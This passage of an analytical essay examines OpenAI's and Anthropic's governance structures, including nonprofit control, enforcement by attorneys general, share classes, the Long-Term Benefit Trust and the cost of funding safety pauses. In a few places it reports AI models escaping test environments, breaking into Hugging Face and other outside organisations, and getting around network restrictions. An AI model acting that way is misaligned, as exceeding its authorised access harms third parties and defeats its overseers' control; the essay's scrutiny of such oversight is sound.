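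Delaying a model is probably easier for the nonprofit than dismissing Altman was. Staff would lose time and perhaps money, but they would keep their leader and have less reason to resign together. A delay would be harder to sustain if the committee blocked an important model for many months while competitors released theirs.

### Who can enforce the terms

The protections have different legal sources, so the same people cannot enforce all of them.

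| Term | Where it is written | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| The Foundation appoints the company's directors | Rights attached to Class N stock | The Foundation |
| Directors consider only the mission on safety and security | The company's charter | The Foundation and probably other large shareholders |
| The committee can halt a release | A contract between the Foundation and the company | The Foundation |
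| The Foundation's directors serve its mission | Nonprofit law | The attorneys general |
| The company reports publicly on its mission each year | The agreements with the attorneys general | The attorneys general |
| OpenAI stops competing with a safer project close to AGI | The OpenAI Charter, a published statement of principles | Probably nobody directly |

The first three terms depend on the Foundation's willingness to act against a company that most of the Foundation's directors help run. If the Foundation does nothing, the attorneys general can step in, because both agreements also cover these terms. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, and OpenAI's mission is to benefit "all of humanity". In California, disputes under the agreement go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The public benefits from the agreements but is not a party to them, so a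 person harmed by an OpenAI model would have to sue on other grounds.

The Foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission for the company or a significant reduction in its Class N rights. The attorney general can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to review the proposal. The notice requirement doesn't give the attorney general a veto, so an attorney general who objected might have to go to court within three weeks to stop the change.

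The California agreement can end only if both parties consent in writing, so OpenAI cannot withdraw alone. A future attorney general could still agree to release it. Voters elect the attorneys general of both states, so the strength of the arrangement will depend partly on who wins those elections and how much attention they give to OpenAI.

The weakest term is the promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that comes close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. OpenAI has to publish the Charter, which makes this promise, and use its principles, but Not For Private Gain points out that the company's legal charter does not contain the promise. An attorney general could complain if OpenAI deleted the Charter, but would find it much harder to prove in court that a rival was close enough to AGI, and careful enough, that OpenAI had to stop competing.

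### The Foundation's $167 billion

The Foundation began 2025 with about $14 million and ended it with about $167 billion. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times article of 1 December 2026 that reported these figures from a tax filing. About $140.2 billion of the year-end total was equity in the company, and $26.8 billion was rights to further shares, presumably the warrant. The total made the Foundation the largest American charity by estimated assets, ahead of Harvard and the Gates Foundation.

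The OpenAI Foundation awarded about $41 million in grants in 2025, more than five times the $7.6 million it granted in 2024. The recipients were more than 200 nonprofits, whose work included job training for young people and mental health support for veterans, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025). The grants equalled 0.025 per cent of the Foundation's year-end assets, though this comparison is a little unfair because it had held its new stake for only two months.

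In March 2026 the Foundation promised to grant at least $1 billion over the following year for health research and for reducing AI's effects on jobs and children. By December it had approved that amount over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*. It has also committed $25 billion in total, which would take 25 years to spend at $1 billion a year, but it has not said when it will spend the money.

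Critics think this is too slow. As a public charity, the Foundation has no minimum payout, whereas a private foundation with $167 billion of investments would have to distribute about $8.4 billion a year. Not For Private Gain adds that Altman expected OpenAI to have a system he would call AGI by the end of 2026, which seems a reason not to save the money for later decades. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, OpenAI has said that keeping the equity lets the Foundation's giving grow with the company's success. This is a fair argument if the shares keep rising, but keeping the equity also leaves nearly all the Foundation's money in one young company.

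The fund does not protect OpenAI from its investors as the Guardian's fund protects the newspaper, because its value would fall with the company's and its stated use is charitable giving. But it could pay for much better supervision. Employing 100 experts at $1 million each would cost $100 million a year, or 0.06 per cent of the Foundation's assets.

In September 2026 there was no public sign that the Foundation employed anyone to oversee the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, had testified in the spring that the nonprofit was "not a research organization" but a "grantmaking organization", and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". His description fits the Foundation's hiring so far, but it omits the committee's duties under the agreements.

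### The incidents and pauses of 2026

The structure's hardest test involved an unreleased OpenAI model. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that stopping the test "was not required". When AI agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company patched it and resumed testing three days later. After the attack, OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

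These were safety decisions, so under the agreements only the mission should have counted. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether managers told the committee about the earlier warnings. The committee's most explicit power is to halt a release, which didn't help because the harm occurred during testing. It also oversees model development, so it could probably have demanded safer tests, but only if it had known that something was wrong. OpenAI later said that the committee would oversee the investigation.

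The company then paused part of its training and testing as another model, Astra, approached what OpenAI classifies as a critical level of ability in cyberattacks. On 18 August it announced new safeguards and slower training, and on 28 August it restarted its largest training run. In late September it paused training of its most capable models after an agent got around network restrictions. Reuters then relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

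Those accounts attribute the decisions to OpenAI, so the committee may have ordered them, recommended them or only heard about them. Management could act without the committee. Under the company's safety policy, a group of employees assesses a model's risks, and Altman or someone he designates decides whether it is safe enough to release. The September decisions came after Christiano joined the committee, but the timing alone is weak evidence that he or the committee caused them.

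Who decided on the pauses matters because managers who start a pause can also end it when they think the problem is solved or a competitor is getting ahead. The committee could in principle withhold a model against the managers' wishes. The pauses show that OpenAI was willing to accept delays in 2026, but they aren't evidence that its nonprofit could have imposed them. Not For Private Gain has asked the company to disclose each use of the committee's authority in its first annual report on the mission, which was due around the end of October.

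### Musk's lawsuit and the planned share offering

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing Altman and others of betraying the charity's mission in pursuit of profit. OpenAI denied this and described Musk, who had founded xAI in 2023, as a competitor trying to slow it down. The case went to trial in California in spring 2026.

The lawsuit did not undo the restructuring. In September the Foundation still held its Class N stock, and the company's charter had not changed since October 2025, according to Not For Private Gain. The case produced useful information because Kolter and Taylor had to answer questions under oath about matters that OpenAI does not normally discuss. But a private lawsuit is an unreliable way to supervise a charity, because few donors could afford one on this scale and Musk had commercial reasons to bring his.

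OpenAI has been preparing to sell shares to the public. In May 2026 it was aiming for a listing as early as September, according to Next Wave Wire's *OpenAI’s $250 Million Jobs Push Arrives* (2026). Inside Philanthropy reports that the company filed confidentially in June but said the timing was undecided. By September, press reports suggested a listing in 2027 or sooner.

A coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labour and philanthropic groups has asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal stock market regulator, to delay the offering or attach conditions until OpenAI fully discloses how the Foundation's control could affect investors. Bracy, a coalition member, notes in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (2026) that the company's charter does not define "safety and security decisions". She also reports that California's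 attorney general has confirmed a continuing investigation into OpenAI. The coalition wants to protect the mission, but its appeal to the SEC relies on investors' interests, and fuller disclosure might lead investors to demand weaker nonprofit control.

Class N should survive a listing unless the Foundation agrees to change it. Investors could ask for such a change as a condition of buying shares, and most of the Foundation directors considering the request would also sit on the board of the company that needed the money. The attorneys general would receive 21 days' notice of the change.

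A listing would also let more people sue, because shareholders with $2 million of stock could then enforce the directors' duties. A foundation or advocacy group that thought the directors were neglecting the mission could afford to sue, although courts would still judge the directors by a lenient standard.

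## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's seven founders left OpenAI in 2020 and started their own company the next year. They wanted people outside the company to choose most of its directors. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect four of the company's seven directors, and its trustees are separate from the board and have no financial stake in the company. At OpenAI, nearly all the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board. But when Anthropic listed on Nasdaq in November 2026, its founders took a majority of the other shareholder votes, and with the employees' support they can apparently overrule the trust.

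### The design of 2023

When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it argued that ordinary company law neglects many of the people AI could harm. Shareholders can elect, remove and sue directors, and customers and suppliers can negotiate their terms, but a member of the public usually has no contract with an AI developer and no say over its directors. Anthropic expected this gap to matter mainly in extreme cases, such as a choice between checking a model for catastrophic risks and releasing it before a competitor. It did not expect the trustees to take part in everyday business.

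Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, but they must first consult the company's directors and chief executive. Morley and colleagues write that the trustees can ask Anthropic for any information or resources they reasonably need. The company may refuse some requests, for example to protect customers' confidential information or avoid clearly excessive expense. Like OpenAI's directors in 2023, the trustees also depend on managers to tell them when there is something to ask about.

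The trust's control share, called Class T, at first let it elect one of five directors. That number would rise to two and then three as time passed or the company raised more money, and Anthropic promised the trust a majority within four years. The company phased in this power to give itself time to correct mistakes in an untried structure. It also created a board seat for investors in its 2023 and later funding rounds. The trust would receive advance notice of actions that could significantly change the company, but it would have to rely on its directors to stop those actions.

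### Whether shareholders could override the trust

Anthropic called the trust an experiment and built in an override. Morley and colleagues describe three ways to change it. The trustees and the shareholders could agree on a change. Until the trust could elect most of the board, the trustees and the directors could also agree on one. Finally, a large enough majority of shareholders could act without the trustees' consent. The required majority would grow as the trust gained power, but Anthropic did not publish the percentages.

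The importance of the third route depends on those percentages. If an override needs 75 per cent of the votes, holders of slightly more than 25 per cent can block it, and if it needs 90 per cent, slightly more than 10 per cent is enough. It also matters who holds these votes, because founders could protect the trust from investors by opposing an override, or might be able to join investors in stripping it of its powers.

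Critics thought the override might make the trust powerless, because trustees who expected shareholders to remove them would avoid decisions that shareholders strongly disliked. The Effective Altruism Forum post *What could be more topical on the EAF* relays a broader charge that Anthropic's trust and board are weak, opaque and open to investors' influence. Anthropic defended the override by arguing that nobody gets such a structure right the first time, so someone must be able to correct it. That is a good reason to have an override, but it doesn't justify keeping the threshold secret.

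The company's charter later settled part of the dispute. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) examined the version in force that October, shortly before the listing, and found no rule that let other shareholders override the trust. Converting the Class T share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent and large majorities of several classes. Any override therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. Morley and colleagues had described a single set of amendment rules for both documents, so either the rules had changed since 2023 or the charter relied on the trust agreement.

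The charter also referred to an unpublished voting agreement that might restrict the trust's choice of directors. Shareholders could not simply vote the Class T share out of the charter, as the critics may have thought. But their more serious complaint, that outsiders could not tell how secure the trust was, was still valid.

### Five classes of stock

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026 and sold shares at $83 each before trading began on 19 November. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how the listing divided votes and profits among the classes of stock, which are summarised in the table.

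| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the founders | One per share, together 49.9 per cent of general votes | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters only | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1 per cent of general votes | No |
| N | Amazon, Google, other business partners and a public benefit fund | Only where the law requires | Yes |
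| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes most directors | No |

General votes cover shareholder proposals and the election of the three directors the trust does not choose. The founders' majority of these votes does not shrink when Anthropic issues new stock or founders give away their own shares. Each founder's ordinary shares also carry 1.6 per cent of the total vote, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. If all seven founders vote the same way, they have about 61 per cent of the vote.

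Each founder has one vote on how to cast the Class F vote, so any four of them can control it, as Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live*. If the founders cannot reach a majority, the Class F vote generally follows the split among Class A votes, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. The founders could deadlock if some of them abstained, or if six remained and divided evenly. Public shareholders might then decide the result, but they cannot cause a deadlock themselves.

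Anthropic's largest suppliers cannot vote their Class N shares. Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026) reports that Amazon owned 14.6 per cent of the company's stock after the offering and Google 13.4 per cent. Chip makers such as Nvidia and Broadcom also bought Class N shares. These suppliers still have contracts that govern when Anthropic can draw on their financing and what happens if it does not pay its rent. Zinner cautions that the contracts are not evidence that any supplier has used them to pressure the company.

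Anthropic also placed 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5 per cent of the company, in its Public Benefit Fund. At the offer price they were worth about $70 billion, slightly more than Harvard's $68 billion endowment in June 2026. The fund could give away about $3.2 billion a year at a payout rate of 4.5 per cent, but like the OpenAI Foundation it depends on a single company's stock.

### The seventh director

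Accounts of Anthropic's board differ on one seat. Stokel-Walker counts four directors whom the trust can appoint and remove, while others describe the trust as choosing three and needing a committee's consent for another. Both descriptions are consistent with Zinner's account of the final prospectus, in which the trust elects four directors but one of them needs an additional approval. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, also includes this seat among the trust's four and calls it "trickier" than the others.

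The trust can therefore fill three of the seven seats alone, one short of a majority. If the board's nominating committee gives the extra approval, at least one founder will have a say, because Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, is a member. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to oversee nominations. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic is exempt because the trust can elect most of its board, which makes Anthropic a "controlled company". This exemption has allowed Amodei to join the committee, which also receives notice of new trustees.

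A refused approval would have the same effect as a vacancy, leaving three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen mainly by the founders' votes. Under the charter in force before the listing, the chief executive could break a tie if he was a director and had no conflict of interest. Dario Amodei, the chief executive and Daniela's brother, would therefore have had the deciding vote on most matters. The trust needs all four seats filled to be sure of outvoting the other directors.

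### Who can outvote whom

The table shows how these rights should work if every seat is filled and at least four founders vote together. It combines the terms reported from the prospectus with Delaware's usual rule that both the directors and the holders of most voting stock must approve a merger or a charter amendment.

| Decision | Who can carry it | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a director elected by the trust | The trust | Apparently nobody |
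| Remove one of the other directors | The founders | Nobody |
| Dismiss the chief executive | Any four directors | Any four directors |
| Sell the company | A majority of directors and the founders | The founders, or the trust's four directors together |
| Drop the public benefit purpose | A majority of directors and the founders | The founders, or the trust's four directors together |
| Change the trust without its consent | Apparently the founders and employees together | Apparently either group |

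The trust cannot dismiss Amodei directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* stresses. The trust's four directors could dismiss him if they all agreed. If one refused, the trustees could replace that director, although one replacement might need the extra approval. This could give the founders time to organise a response.

Neither the founders nor the trust alone can sell Anthropic. A hostile buyer that acquired every Class A share would have only 49.9 per cent of the general vote, so it could not elect even one director against the founders' wishes. Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that the structure could hinder an unwanted merger or tender offer, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, relaying a CNBC report.

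The public benefit purpose has much the same protection. Elon Musk's xAI could quietly give up its public benefit status because no independent holder had to consent. At Anthropic, the founders would need support from at least one director chosen by the trust, and the trust could replace a director who seemed likely to agree. This protection is probably the clearest advantage of dividing control between two groups.

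The main threat to the trust comes from inside the company. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders can overrule the trust with the employees' support. Employees vote through Class E, whose votes depend almost entirely on how many shares employees have pledged to charity. The pledges reduce their personal gain from a higher share price, but they may still want the company to be worth more for the sake of the charities. Stokel-Walker reports that changes need substantial agreement from several parties, so the founders would probably have to persuade many employees rather than a few colleagues.

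OpenAI's employees reversed Sam Altman's dismissal in 2023 by threatening to resign. Anthropic's employees could make the same threat and also vote. If the trust's directors dismissed a popular chief executive, they might have only a few days to win over the staff before the founders tried to change the trust. The directors could lose even if they had good reasons, if they explained them badly.

### When the founders leave

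The founders' Class F voting share has no fixed expiry date, but certain events, such as the dissolution of the company that holds it, can end it. It also ends after departures leave fewer than three founders eligible for 90 consecutive days. Libnanews reports that the final prospectus then adds 450 days, after which Anthropic takes back the share without payment. The founders' control could therefore last another 540 days, or about a year and a half, after the number of eligible founders falls below three.

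At least five of the original seven founders would have to leave before this process began. Until then, each departure would leave fewer people in control of the same 50.1 per cent. If three founders remained, any two could decide the vote, even if they had given away nearly all their ordinary shares.

Once the Class F shares are gone, Class A holders will decide general votes. The board will also divide into three groups of similar size with staggered three-year terms, according to KSL. Companies have often used this arrangement to slow hostile takeovers, because a buyer cannot replace all the directors at one annual meeting. Most large American companies have instead moved towards electing every director annually.

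Classes E and F expire together, but the trust's share remains. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on. It should be stronger, since the founders and employees could no longer use their special votes against it. But the people who designed the company would also be gone, and the trustees might be choosing directors for managers they did not know well. KSL adds that the directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions if someone outside the trust obtained its share.

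### What the trust has done

The trust's most visible work has been choosing directors. Its appointees include Jay Kreps, a software executive who joined in 2024, and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix. In April 2026 it added Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug maker Novartis. A pseudonymous author, loops, infers by elimination that the trust also chose Chris Liddell, a former White House official, though Anthropic did not mention the trust when it announced his appointment.

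If that inference is right, Narasimhan's arrival gave the trust's appointees four of the seven seats, within the four years that Anthropic had promised. That majority lasted only a few weeks, because Kreps resigned in May, presumably over a conflict of interest. The trust had still not replaced him in early October. During those months, its appointees could tie a vote but needed another director's support to win one.

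The trustees have changed even more than the directors. Of the first five, only Neil "Buddy" Shah, who chairs the trust and runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, was still serving when Anthropic published its prospectus. One seat was empty, and the other three trustees were Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security. Bernanke joined in June 2026 and Stubbs in October.

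Paul Christiano, one of the first trustees, now sits on the safety committee of OpenAI's nonprofit. None of the four trustees named in the prospectus is known mainly for AI safety research, and Mowshowitz describes the trust as a good governance body rather than a safety body. Bernanke's experience could help Anthropic in a financial crisis, and Fontaine's could help in a dispute with the government. But the trustees will probably have to rely on Anthropic's own researchers or hire outside advisers to judge whether a model is safe.

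There is no clear public example of the trust removing a director or forcing managers to change course. So far it has mostly appointed directors, which is much easier than confronting them or the managers. Still, directors who know the trust can replace them may behave differently from directors who answer to investors.

### The pledge to pause and the summer's pauses

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, linked the training of more capable models to stronger safeguards. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* recounts that the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if a model's abilities get ahead of those safeguards. A longtime critic recalled employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company as Ulysses was bound to the mast to keep him from steering towards the sirens.

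In February 2026, Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause AI development so that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The pledge was part of a company policy, not the charter, so Anthropic could change it without asking shareholders or a court.

If the trustees objected to this change, they did not stop it. The trust was in a weak position to do so. Narasimhan had not yet joined the board, so the trust's appointees held at most three of the six filled seats. They could have tied a vote but not outvoted the other directors.

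The trustees may have agreed with the new policy. A developer that pauses alone may lose its influence over the technology while less careful rivals carry on, and trustees who believed this could support the policy without betraying the trust's purpose. The episode is therefore weak evidence that the trust failed, but stronger evidence that the trust does not make the company's other promises permanent, because the trustees have to decide each time whether a promise still serves the mission.

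In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during badly configured tests. According to its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it then halted its external cyberattack evaluations and paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks. Managers probably made these decisions. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the prospectus gives the trust no authority over daily management or strategy, though trustees may give advice.

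A longer pause would probably need the directors' support, and it is unclear who would make the final decision on a dangerous release. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule in the prospectus leaving such decisions to the board. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, made up of Narasimhan and Liddell. OpenAI's equivalent has a documented power to halt a release. If Anthropic's committee lacks that power, it would need the support of the full board or the managers to halt one.

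Competition also limits what any of these people can do. Mowshowitz takes the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will not slow down unless the whole industry does, although it will let in outside evaluators. Anthropic also expects to lose to its rivals if it does not use AI to speed up its research. Directors who share that view will see a long pause as a danger to the mission as well as to profits, whoever appointed them.

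### The dispute with the Defense Department

Anthropic designed the trust mainly to balance the interests of investors and the public, but in 2026 the company also came under pressure from the government. Google and OpenAI agreed to let the Defense Department use their models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused and kept its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, responded by sanctioning Anthropic under two supply-chain laws, according to askhoma's *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*. This was a more serious threat than losing one customer, because a company that the government treats as a supply-chain risk may also lose business from contractors worried about their own government work.

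A federal court in northern California ruled on 27 August 2026 that the department's designation was unlawful retaliation. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* reports that the court then closed the case. Hegseth had used two laws, so a ruling on one designation may not have removed every restriction. The judgment also cannot make the department buy from Anthropic again, just as Harvard's victory could not guarantee the university new research grants.

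The trust probably contributed little to this outcome. The government has no vote at Anthropic, so it could not replace the directors, and the trust has no money to make up for lost sales. Anthropic's other customers helped more. The company earned $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), and could afford both a long lawsuit and the loss of a government buyer.

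The trust might have mattered more if investors had wanted to settle, though they elected only one director before the listing and so could not have forced a settlement through the board. Public shareholders now have even less power to do so. A similar dispute could still hurt Anthropic by lowering its share price, especially if employees paid partly in stock blamed the directors for their losses.

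### The charge of founder entrenchment

The founders' voting share was a late addition. According to The Legal 500, Anthropic's first confidential draft of its prospectus did not include the share and left control with the trust. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* first reported the plan in August 2026, citing two unnamed people. In September, The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported, again from unnamed sources, that the company was asking shareholders to approve it. The public prospectus later confirmed the new share.

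Anthropic's explanation is that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* also reports Anthropic's warning that decisions made for the mission may conflict with investors' financial interests, even in the long term. Each founder has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity. Without a special class of shares, they would lose votes as they donated, so founders who wanted to keep control would have a reason to delay donating.

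The company has a reasonable case for protecting the three seats that the trust does not fill. If public shareholders elected those directors, an investor who won all three seats would need the support of only one of the trust's directors to control the board. The founders' share prevents this. It also spreads power among seven people, whereas Musk and Mark Zuckerberg each control a company more or less alone.

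Critics can reply that the trust already shielded most of the board from investors, so the new share did more to strengthen the founders against everyone else, including the trust, than to protect the mission from investors. Investors in the 2023 funding round had been promised their own director, and that seat now depends on a vote the founders control. Frazier also told Stokel-Walker that the founders' role in choosing the first trustees could either help preserve the mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence.

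Lichtenberg cites calculations by Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, that listed technology companies with more than one class of stock beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. But founders of unusually promising companies can more easily demand extra votes, so the votes may not have caused the difference. Shareholders' returns are also weak evidence of whether a company handles a dangerous product responsibly.

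Founder control at Meta protected managers from shareholders who wanted more caution. In August 2026 the company agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety. According to The Straits Times, it had for years resisted shareholder activists who raised the subject at its annual meetings. Anthropic's public shareholders could likewise all vote for a safety measure and still lose.

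The structure therefore works best when investors want to move faster than the founders. If the founders moved too fast, the trust's directors could outvote them, but only if the trustees had filled all four seats and recognised the danger in time. They would also need enough employee support to survive the founders' response.

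## Whether a developer of hazardous AI should be insulated, and at what cost

Anthropic's trust can replace most of the company's directors, but it has no money to keep the company going if they give up revenue for safety. An endowment big enough to do that would cost more than a trillion dollars. A reserve for a pause of a year or two would cost far less, and Anthropic probably has enough cash for one. The case for protecting the people who decide to halt a dangerous model is fairly strong, but those people need better information than trustees usually have, and their decision does not bind the developer's rivals.

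### The cost of endowing a frontier developer

Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on computing in 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi. Paying that bill every year at a payout rate of 4.5 per cent would take an endowment of about $162 billion ($7.3 billion / 0.045), more than twice the size of Harvard's. This excludes salaries and the company's other expenses.

The same report put Anthropic's cloud computing agreements at around $450 billion over the next seven to ten years. That averages $45 to $64 billion a year, and covering it would take an endowment of $1.0 to $1.4 trillion.

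Press totals for Anthropic's future spending differ widely because they count different things. *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, a Reuters story carried by CNA, covers six partners and includes both equipment leases and cloud services. About 80 per cent of that $518 billion is non-cancelable or payable regardless of use. MarketWatch's later estimate of $807 billion also includes spending that Anthropic may never make, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. Some of the difference is due to timing, since Mint's *Anthropic has more cash than Nvidia and Apple combined* reports that Anthropic signed agreements worth about $245 billion after 30 June.

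In its filing of 10 November, the company put its own total at $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that these run to 2045, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027. That yearly figure is more useful than the total for sizing an endowment, and is slightly above the top of the range implied by the $450 billion. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that the five largest deals will average $103 billion a year once suppliers have delivered all the equipment.

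| Yearly cost | Amount | Endowment needed at 4.5 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Computing in 2025 | $7.3 billion | $162 billion |
| Cloud agreements, averaged over seven to ten years | $45 to $64 billion | $1.0 to $1.4 trillion |
| Commitments due in the year to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $1.6 trillion |
| Five largest deals after full delivery | $103 billion | $2.3 trillion |

Anthropic's market value was about $2 trillion after its first day of trading, so the last endowment in the table would be worth more than the company.

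Even these figures are too low if costs keep growing quickly. If a fund earns a yearly return r and costs grow at a yearly rate g, the endowment needed is:

E = C / (r − g)

An endowment that earns 7 per cent a year, and whose costs grow by 2.5 per cent, can pay out the usual 4.5 per cent. If costs grow faster than the fund earns, no endowment is large enough to last forever. Anthropic's spending on computing nearly quadrupled between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, from $2.33 billion to $8.95 billion.

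Customers already pay part of the developer's costs. Serving them took at most 27 per cent of the computing bill in the first half of 2026 and brought in $16.3 billion. Tom's Hardware estimates that training, research and internal use took at least $5.93 billion in those six months, or about $12 billion a year. Covering that would require an endowment of about $264 billion.

Endowing safety research alone would cost much less. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that safety work took up about 6 per cent of Anthropic's research computing in one week that the company sampled in July. Six per cent of $12 billion is roughly $700 million a year, which a $16 billion endowment could cover. This estimate is very rough because it uses one week's data, but the endowment would be less than a quarter of what Anthropic's Public Benefit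 Fund was worth at the offer price. The endowment would protect the safety researchers' computing budget, but they would still need the company's permission to study its newest models.

### A reserve for a pause

A developer that wants to stop for a year needs only enough money for that year. If it has a reserve R, yearly costs C and remaining yearly revenue Y, the reserve lasts for this many years:

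T = R / (C − Y)

Anthropic had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments on 30 June 2026. If it had no revenue, it could pay the average cloud bill in the table for about two to three years, or the commitments due in the year to September 2027 for about 22 months. The offering should have added about $79.4 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

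A pause in training would not end sales of existing models. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter, or $68 billion a year at that rate, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*. If half of that revenue disappeared, the other half and the June reserve would together cover the $70.7 billion bill for about three and a half years. Other costs would shorten that period considerably. Revenue could also fall faster, because many of the largest customers have no long contracts and two of them supplied nearly a quarter of revenue in 2025, as Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller* reports.

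Dario Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of disaster, if developers used the time for safety research (quoted in Moran 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). Anthropic could probably pay for a pause of that length with the cash it has, so money is not the main obstacle.

The terms of computing contracts affect how long a reserve lasts. In September, Reuters described Anthropic's agreements with xAI as largely cancelable at 90 days' notice. Anthropic later expanded them and expected to pay about $3.1 billion a month once it had all the capacity, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. If it can still cancel them, it could save about $37 billion a year during a long pause. But its agreements with Google require it to pay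 the difference if it uses less than it promised. Paying a little more for the right to cancel may be a cheaper way to prepare for a pause than saving more cash.

### Why investors' cash is not an endowment

If the June reserve were held as an endowment, it would produce about $5.9 billion a year indefinitely. That would have covered four-fifths of the 2025 computing bill, but it is 8 per cent of the commitments for the year to September 2027. A company that spends the reserve during one pause will have none of it left for a later pause.

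The reserve isn't designated for any particular purpose either, so directors can spend it on chips instead of saving it for a pause. The investors who supplied it mostly expect growth. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* estimates that Anthropic needs hundreds of billions of dollars in annual revenue to recoup its commitments.

Some of Anthropic's financing would also become more expensive during a pause. To cover lease payments, it may issue Broadcom up to $42 billion of convertible notes, which are debt that can be exchanged for shares. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*, citing Fortune, reports that the interest rate rises from 9 per cent to 13 per cent if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions. On the full amount, that would add about $1.7 billion a year. Broadcom could then convert the notes at 85 per cent of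 the share price, so $100 of debt would buy about $118 of stock. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic warned investors that slower growth could raise the risk of default.

A developer could make part of its reserve more like an endowment by giving it to a purpose trust that pays out only during a safety halt. Directors could then no longer spend that money on expansion. They might call an ordinary commercial delay a safety halt to get at it, so the trustees would need a way to check why work had stopped. Shareholders would also object to leaving tens of billions of dollars idle.

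### Why someone without a stake should be able to stop a release

Shareholders can lose no more than the value of their shares, but a serious AI accident could cost other people far more. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer worth $2 trillion can release a model now or test it for another six months. Releasing it now earns an extra $10 billion but adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster costing $50 trillion. The expected harm is $50 billion, of which shareholders bear at most $2 billion. Releasing now therefore gives shareholders an expected gain of at least $8 billion and leaves other people at least $48 billion worse off in expectation, unless earlier access is worth that much to users. A decision-maker without shares is more likely to take the harm to other people into account.

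Anthropic's prospectus gives this argument some support. Wang and Soni report that the company expects new models to increase customers' use of its products, and therefore revenue. The company described safety work as "resource-intensive" without disclosing how much it spends. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to have confidence in its systems. Unless someone independent checks, the managers who benefit from a release also decide how long is necessary.

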